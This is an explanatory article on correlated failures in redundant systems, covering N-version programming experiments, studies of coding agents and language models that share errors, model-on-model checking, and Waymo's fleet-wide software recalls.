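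The critics considered 200 tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable programs. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) provides better evidence. It describes a second large experiment, in which sixty programmers at four universities produced twenty versions of an aerospace program. The development process was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the experiment. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also found that the programs did not fail independently.

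The critics also cited contrary evidence from a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 that the programmers removed before acceptance. But the UCLA team counted faults and did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Such a count can miss joint failures, because many of the faults behind them in Knight and Leveson's programs looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made it 64 pages long and left the six programs much less room to differ.

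All of these university experiments used students. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional experience, but this participant's program failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none. One case is not enough to conclude that professionals in general would do no better.

Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, in which case the voter would return no answer rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns no answer when one is needed has also failed. This is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control, but less so of a railway signal, which can turn red when the voter returns no answer.

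Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, identifies a more serious limit on how far the result generalises. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition has no visible effect while another condition is true. When all the other conditions are false, mistakes in that condition become visible in every program that contains them, so the programs fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their mistakes are unrelated. The anti-missile program combines many conditions in this way, and Bishop reports that this *error masking* could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. The task may therefore have been close to a worst case. But joint failures also limited the benefit of voting in the four-university experiment, where the program offered little scope for masking.

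### Independence requires equally difficult inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) appeared a year before the journal paper on the 27 programs. It uses a model to show why writing programs separately does not make their failures independent, even if the programmers are perfectly isolated from each other.

Let θ(x) again be the chance of failure on input x, but taken over all the programs that people might write for a specification, not over repeated runs of one system. Now draw two of those programs at random. On any particular input x, the draws do not affect each other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². In use, the input is also random, and x arrives with frequency Q(x). The probability that both programs fail is therefore

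P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average of θ(x) over the inputs that arrive and Var(θ) is its variance.

The first term, E[θ]², is the square of the average failure rate, which is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every input the programs receive. Two separately written programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, the programs fail together more often.

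As with repeated runs of system B, one failure is evidence that the input is difficult. If the first program fails on an input, the second program's chance of failing on it rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

For example, suppose that half of all programs fail on each input in a particular 1% of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025 of inputs, which is 100 times as many. A majority vote among three programs is no more reliable than a single program, because on the 1% of inputs where programs fail, the majority is also wrong half the time.

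The table compares this case with three others that have the same average failure rate of 0.5%.

| Chance that a version fails, θ(x) | Two versions fail together | Majority of three fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 on every input | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 on 5% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 on 0.625% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.4% | 0.56% |

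An engineer who knows only the average failure rate cannot tell whether voting will cut failures by a factor of 67 or slightly increase them.

Eckhardt and Lee considered a milder case with invented but plausible figures. About 99% of inputs caused no failures, no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single program failed on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. Five programs would have been enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they had failed independently, but the variation in difficulty between inputs raised the number needed to seventeen.

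The formula describes the average over all pairs of programs that people might have written. A particular pair can do better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. But the developers of a new system cannot calculate in advance how often their programs will fail together. As Littlewood and colleagues point out in their 2001 review, estimating θ(x) for even one input would require many separately written programs. The developers have to measure the rate of joint failures instead, and for very reliable systems that takes an impractical amount of testing.

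### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to cover teams that must work in different ways, such as with different programming languages or testing methods. An input that is difficult for teams using method A may then be easy for teams using method B, so each method has its own function, θA(x) or θB(x). A program from each method fails on x with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

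P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

When two programs are written with different methods, A and B, the covariance replaces the variance and can be negative. If inputs that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose that programs from each method fail half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, and that the two sets of difficult inputs do not overlap. Two programs written with method A then fail together on 0.25% of inputs, while a program from A and a program from B never fail together. Mixing methods also carries little risk, because 2θAθB is never more than θA² + θB², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair.

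Bishop describes real faults that behave this way. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor, and a later study switched individual faults on and off to measure how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than independence would predict. One program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so they were never both wrong on the same input. Nobody had planned this, and the researchers discovered it only by analysing the faults afterwards.

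To make separately written programs fail on different inputs, developers need to know which development methods lead to mistakes on different inputs. In the experiments that Bishop reviews, changing the programming language, the obvious option, seemed to have little effect on how many faults were shared, although it did affect how many faults programmers made.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

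AI coding agents make such tests much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to agents built on 23 models. The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and each model attempted one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Those 48 programs then ran on the same one million random inputs.

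Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). This comparison understates the dependence because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly three-quarters of the 115. The 17 Rust programs alone had joint failures on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected under independence.

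Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. The two circles differ if the triangle has an angle greater than 90°. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. A program that makes this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

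Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agents. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents. However, none of the programs that Codex contributed failed on any of the million inputs.

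Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with a majority vote in each.

| | Single programs | Votes among three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Almost all of the improvement came from failures that the programs did not share. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs fails on those inputs if at least two of the three are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. That would give an average of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures per group, close to the 130.99 that Ron and colleagues measured.

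On this account, the average program's 387 failures consist of about 157 on the shared inputs and about 230 elsewhere. Voting almost eliminated the failures elsewhere but reduced those on the shared inputs only to 131. These shared-input counts correspond to a 37.5% chance that a randomly chosen program contains the shared fault and a 31% chance that at least two programs in a group of three do.

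### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification provides limited evidence about coding agents in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages and with three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, many of which covered extreme cases such as the largest permitted input.

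They measured what share of the possible benefit a vote achieved. Let R₁ be the average reliability of the programs in a group, where reliability means the chance of passing every test for a problem. Let Rᵥ be the reliability of their majority vote, and let Rᵢ be what the vote would achieve if the programs failed independently. The share is then

(Rᵥ − R₁) / (Rᵢ − R₁).

Voting achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given for groups of three programs, and 44% for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

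The choice of model mattered most. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share of the possible gain they achieved fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages helped a little, but mixing prompts barely helped, even though one style of prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The best combination was GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

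Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs used summary quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged on it. On another problem, many programs ran out of time on the same large inputs because they took time proportional to the size of the input instead of using a direct formula.

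These figures do not apply directly to the best current models. The team left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and removed problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences. The comparison with independence also assumes that each program is equally likely to fail every test. Tests vary in difficulty, so we would expect a share below 1 from Eckhardt and Lee's result alone, even if the models had nothing in common except which tests they were more likely to fail.

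### Difficult inputs and unclear specifications

Programs may share failures because some inputs are difficult to handle correctly, or because the specification is unclear and many programmers misread it in the same way. Both causes raise θ(x) on particular inputs, so the formula can't be used to tell them apart. Rewriting an unclear specification can prevent misreadings, but it may not help a programmer who gets the geometry wrong.

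Early experiments suggested that separately written programs fail on the same inputs because of faults in their specifications. Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor-shutdown programs in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing did. In the experiment with teams from England, Norway and Finland, comparing the finished programs revealed only faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Later projects controlled specifications more carefully, and one from 1993 found no specification faults after acceptance testing.

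Clear specifications have not made failures independent. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier team had helped to debug. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems that each have a precise statement and one correct behaviour, and the models' failures were still correlated.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults mostly suggests otherwise. They found one real ambiguity, about how to measure an angle, and it affected some of the programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The circumcircle mistake was far more common, and it is an error of geometry. Under the specification, the programs should have tested whether the points fit inside a circle, but those with this mistake tested a different condition.

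Difficulty therefore seems to be the more general cause, and ambiguity adds to it. An input can be difficult without looking complicated. The circumcircle is a tempting shortcut because it gives the right answer for many triangles, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults may be more likely than others to survive testing, because a compiler or a test easily catches a slip that only one person makes. If so, more ordinary testing will reduce the number of faults but increase the proportion of the remaining faults that are shared.

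### The case for voting anyway

Voting can still greatly improve reliability when programs fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, recalculated the results of the 1986 experiment and found that groups of three failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed several hundred times less often than single programs.

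In 1997, Hatton used figures like these to argue for N-version programming. He claimed that three programs of ordinary quality, combined by a vote, would be more reliable than one excellent program that cost as much to produce, even though the three programs' failures are dependent. He also expected the advantage to grow as the programs became more reliable.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time. The advantage of voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. In the four-university experiment, the factor ranged from about 2 to 64 depending on which sensors had failed, and was smallest when the individual programs were most reliable. So better programs do not always benefit more from voting.

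Researchers also disagree about whether a fixed amount of effort is better spent on one program or several. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a researcher's blog post, reports that Lui Sha asked in 2001 whether a team with limited time should build one program or divide its effort between three. Sha concluded, contrary to Hatton, that one was almost always better. The experiments with students don't settle this, because nearly all of them compared the programs' combined vote with the individual programs, rather than with a single program that had received three times the work.

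Voting is usually more reliable than the average program, but often not more reliable than the best one. Nogueira and colleagues found that GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97. A developer who can identify the best program in advance should therefore use it alone. When that isn't possible, voting protects against choosing a bad program, as it did with the one that failed 10,469 times. Coding agents have made the extra programs cheap to write, which strengthens Hatton's case, although a developer could also use the agents to test and review one program more thoroughly.

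A pair of programs can do better than a vote among three when the system can safely stop. It stops whenever the two disagree, so it is in danger only if both are wrong. Bishop calculates that if 90% of programs have no faults, a randomly chosen pair includes at least one faultless program 99% of the time, while at least two of three are faultless 97% of the time. But the two programs can still share faults. In the example where half of all programmers get 1% of inputs wrong, a pair would still miss half of either program's failures.

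Bishop therefore recommends N-version programming mainly where the requirements are well established and the programs already have few faults, as in railway signalling. In other cases, he suggests introducing differences at a higher level than the program. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so shutdown doesn't depend on a vote between them.

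## How far different AI models share their errors

A vote can also combine answers from different AI models. How much a second model adds depends partly on how closely it is related to the first. *Copies* of one model have the same weights (the stored numbers that training produces), so every copy has the same failure probability θ(x), and asking a second copy is the same as running the first one again. Models of one *family*, such as the larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama, have different weights but usually share a design and much of their training data. Models from *different makers* may still have learned from many of the same web pages by similar methods.

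Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models that anyone can download 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured how many powers of ten each answer was off by. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Errors were not detectably more similar between models of the same family than between other pairs.

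If every pair among N answers has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them all is only as good as averaging

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models are worth 1.65. However many answers one adds, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 for different models.

### Measuring the overlap

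On multiple-choice questions, the simplest measure of shared errors is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on four-option questions and a ninth of the time on ten-option questions. This measure ignores how often the models are wrong on the same questions. An older measure, *error consistency*, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

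Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes account of both, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. A language model assigns a probability to each option, so the chance that two models agree on a question is the sum over options of p₁(o)p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities they give option o. The average of this over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement expected by chance is

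c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1)),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on the right answer and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. CAPA is then

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

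The table shows how the measures differ for four imaginary pairs of models. Every model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and puts all its probability on one option.

| How the two models err | Same answer when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA | Same wrong answer, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 33% | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| On unrelated questions, but with the same wrong answer whenever both err | 100% | 0 | 0.08 | 4% |
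| On the same questions, with wrong answers picked at random | 33% | 1 | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| On the same questions, with the same wrong answers | 100% | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The last column matters most to an operator who looks for errors by comparing the two models' answers, because the models don't disagree when they make the same error. Of the three measures, only CAPA ranks the four pairs in the same order as that column. But CAPA's chance level assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, so a trick question that leads every model to the same wrong answer will raise the CAPA of any pair.

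### Overlap between pairs of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often over 350 models agreed on wrong answers. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

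Coming from the same company explains only a small part of why models share errors. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. A shared company added about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, whereas raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 13.

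Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Shared errors can affect people even when the models' outputs are not combined by vote. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers who each used one of the models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. When 20 employers each used a different model, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure does not measure error alone. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes an analysis that also found failures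 recurring across models in vision, language and speech systems.

### When every model fails at once

How often each pair of models fails together does not determine how often the majority of a group is wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one arrangement, all three fail on the first question and a different model fails on each of the others. In another, no model fails on the first question and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both arrangements, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one, so every pairwise measure of joint failure is the same. But the majority is wrong on one question in the first arrangement and on three in the second.

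*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router that sends each question to one model, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The first version, from June 2026, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, so the models appeared to share a weakness that pairwise measures missed.

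That result was wrong. In September, the study's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reported an audit that traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. In one case, the software cut off an answer. The other 16 were grading defects, such as a reference answer written as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no model's response could match. The corrected count is 0 out of 330.

The June version also reported that every model failed on 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions asked without their multiple-choice options. Most of those 10 turned out to be unanswerable without the options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that passed a screen for this problem. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, only one question was still missed by every model, and the audit's raters judged it ambiguous.

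Zero failures in 330 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The audit is also consistent with the overlap between pairs of models, because β falls to zero as soon as one model out of 67 is right, even if the other 66 agree on a wrong answer. The corrected study shows that, on these benchmarks, at least one model almost always gave the right answer, and the remaining difficulty was knowing which model to trust.

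### Explanations for the overlap

Models might share errors because they learned from the same data or because their makers use the same methods. But they can also appear to share errors when the answer key is wrong or when a question would mislead anyone.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because the models give the same right answer and it is marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of a benchmark's four-option questions, and two models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model is actually right 60% of the time, the two will give the same answer on 35% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, barely above chance. If each is actually right 95% of the time, that share rises to 87%, and CAPA rises from 0.01 to 0.26. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that overlap rises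 with accuracy, but they took the benchmarks' keys as given, so wrong keys may account for part of the rise.

Flawed questions explain most of the few cases in which nearly every model in one study chose the same wrong answer, but they do not seem to explain the general overlap in errors between pairs of models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. At least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer on seven questions, six of which had either a wrong answer key or more than one right option. But all 37 models failed on 160 questions, and on many of these their wrong answers varied, which a single wrong key would not explain. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their estimation questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those changed the average error that the models shared by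 only about 5%. Someone has to read the questions to check whether they are flawed, as in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where experts attribute each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark.

The way a test is run can also create patterns in errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions looked related when a whole pass over the benchmark used the same random seed or worked examples, but not when each answer was drawn independently. Across 24 models, the largest error pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

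Testing whether difficult questions explain the overlap requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the disagreement among 100 people who answered each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39 on these questions. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models. The correlation fell to 0.06. By the formula for N_eff, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

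Questions that are hard for people therefore explain little of the overlap in this test. The overlap could still come from questions that mislead language models but not people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and about half of their wrong answers on these questions were "contradiction", which was the majority answer among people only 16.5% of the time. The models may share a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction, and the "right" answer here is only what most people said.

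Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for misleading options by comparing each pair's agreement on wrong answers, among 38 models, with the agreement among the other 36 on the same questions. An option that misleads every model raises both figures, so its effect largely cancels out. They also measured how differently the two models write by compressing their responses to unrelated prompts, because texts with a similar structure compress better together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22). Some of the overlap is therefore specific to particular pairs of models. But the comparison also cancels out errors that every model learned from the same data, so it cannot measure how much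 shared data contributes.

Forecasts are checked against what happens, so they need neither an answer key nor a set of answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The high correlation may mean that the models share a fault, or only that they use the same information. Even two forecasters who knew the exact probability of every event would have an error correlation of 1, because an unlikely outcome would make both wrong by the same amount.

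The direct way to find out why models share errors is to vary how they are trained. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) did this with image classifiers. Models that differed only in their random starting point made similar errors. Errors became less correlated as training methods diverged, and were least correlated between models trained on different datasets. For large language models, the evidence is only observational. Goel and colleagues found that error overlap rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that this tuning contributes. They also found that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to make errors differ. They point out that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Shared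 data could plausibly explain much of the overlap, but no study cited here separates its effect from that of shared methods.

### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and an error that both models make will pass the check. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, 95% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, only 83% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% without a check.

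*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more accurate the answers a model accepts after checking are than all the answers it checks, using 37 models and nine sets of tasks. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

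Self-checking adds little, perhaps partly because newer models already do it while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

A model that grades answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues simulated the simplest case, in which the judge marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of more accurate models.

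Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models. A judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA between the judge and the model it was grading. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model will tend to agree with a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

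Adding more judges does not correct the errors they share. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

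### Making models differ

The easiest way to reduce overlap is to choose existing models that differ. Tieman and Markou used their compression measure to select sets of five models and compared them with other sets of equal accuracy. Under a majority vote, the selected sets gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for the other sets. When four of the five models had to agree, the selected sets answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

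Mixing models reduces accuracy if some are much weaker than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the mixture's best model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports a similar pattern, in figures that predate the audit. On difficult questions, a simple vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. However, three models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points.

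Letting models discuss their answers does not make their errors independent. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate between copies of the same model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

Developers can also train models to differ. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, note that training models to give different outputs has often made them less accurate, because it rewards a model for avoiding an answer that may be right. They instead trained models to represent the input differently in their internal layers. This reduced the overlap in errors only slightly but raised the accuracy of the combined models.

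A checker that is not a learned model can differ more from the model it checks. A short program can test whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, and it will not repeat a language model's mistake in filling the grid. Likewise, running code can expose an error that a second model reading the code would miss. But such checks cover only what someone can state exactly. Designers of physical systems can use different sensors, such as radar alongside a camera, so that glare does not affect both. But if one model interprets the signals from both sensors, a fault in that model can still cause it to misinterpret both.

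## One fault in every copy of a deployed system

In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars that run the same software have the same failure probability θ(x) in any given situation x. These copies do not vote or check one another, and a fault they share has more chances to cause harm as the fleet grows.

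Vehicle manufacturers must report safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The report form has a field for the percentage of recalled units that have the defect. The figure can be low for a mechanical part, because only some units may have come from a bad batch. Waymo has repeatedly entered 100% for its software, including for 1,212 cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

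### Floods and construction zones

A single car prompted the flood recall of May 2026. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that 100% of 3,791 vehicles had the defect. One incident was enough to recall them all because any of them might have done the same on that road, whereas engineers would have learned little about the other 3,790 from one worn tyre bursting.

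The 100% is the share of recalled cars that had the fault, and failures were far rarer. The figure is also partly a matter of definition, because Waymo chose which cars to recall based on their software.

Waymo based its construction-zone recall in June on more incidents. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, again with the defect in 100% of them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars notice and respond to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said his car went down the construction lane at 70 mph while "no one was picking up".

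Waymo gave two possible causes, which could act together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, better sensors alone would not correct the mistake, because a car could detect the closure and enter it anyway, much as the car in April had detected the flood.

The company restricted freeway driving again on May 19, began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25. By June 29, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

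### Two fleets with the same average

Two imaginary fleets of 4,000 cars each show why a shared fault matters even if it does not raise the average number of failures. In the first fleet, each car has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing each day, independently of the others. In the second, every car has the same fault, and the situation that triggers it arises on one day in 100. On such a day, 100 cars encounter it and fail. Both fleets average one failure a day.

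| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | about 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of no failures in 60 days | practically zero | 55% |

The first fleet would have a day with ten or more failures about once in 25,000 years, and the second would have three or four such days a year. Towing companies, fire departments and anyone else who has to deal with the failures need to plan for those days. But the second fleet also has a better than even chance of going two months without a failure, and during that time it would look safer than the first.

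The correlation between cars that produces this difference is very small. If n cars each fail with probability p on a given day, and the failures of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the second fleet, ρ is about 0.025 if the 100 cars are a random selection each time. An engineer who compared the records of two cars would never notice a correlation that low, but with 4,000 cars it multiplies the variance by 99.

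The difference grows with fleet size. If both fleets become five times as large and the same share of cars meets the trigger, the first will average five failures a day and seldom have more than 12, while the second will have 500 on a bad day.

Waymo's construction-zone events look more like the second fleet's. The company listed 13 events over the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. If each had fallen on a random day in that period, independently of the rest, the chance of seven or more on one day would be about one in two million. This estimate is rough because the period starts and ends with an incident and Waymo mentions other events that it does not list. Clustering also doesn't prove a software fault, since badly placed cones could mislead seven human drivers on the same night, but Waymo traced these events to its software.

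### Failures after the repair

The problem continued after the June update. According to Rivers, the recall documents filed in November list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury.

Sources disagree on the date of the last three. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on November 17, places the same event in the previous week, which fits November 9 better.

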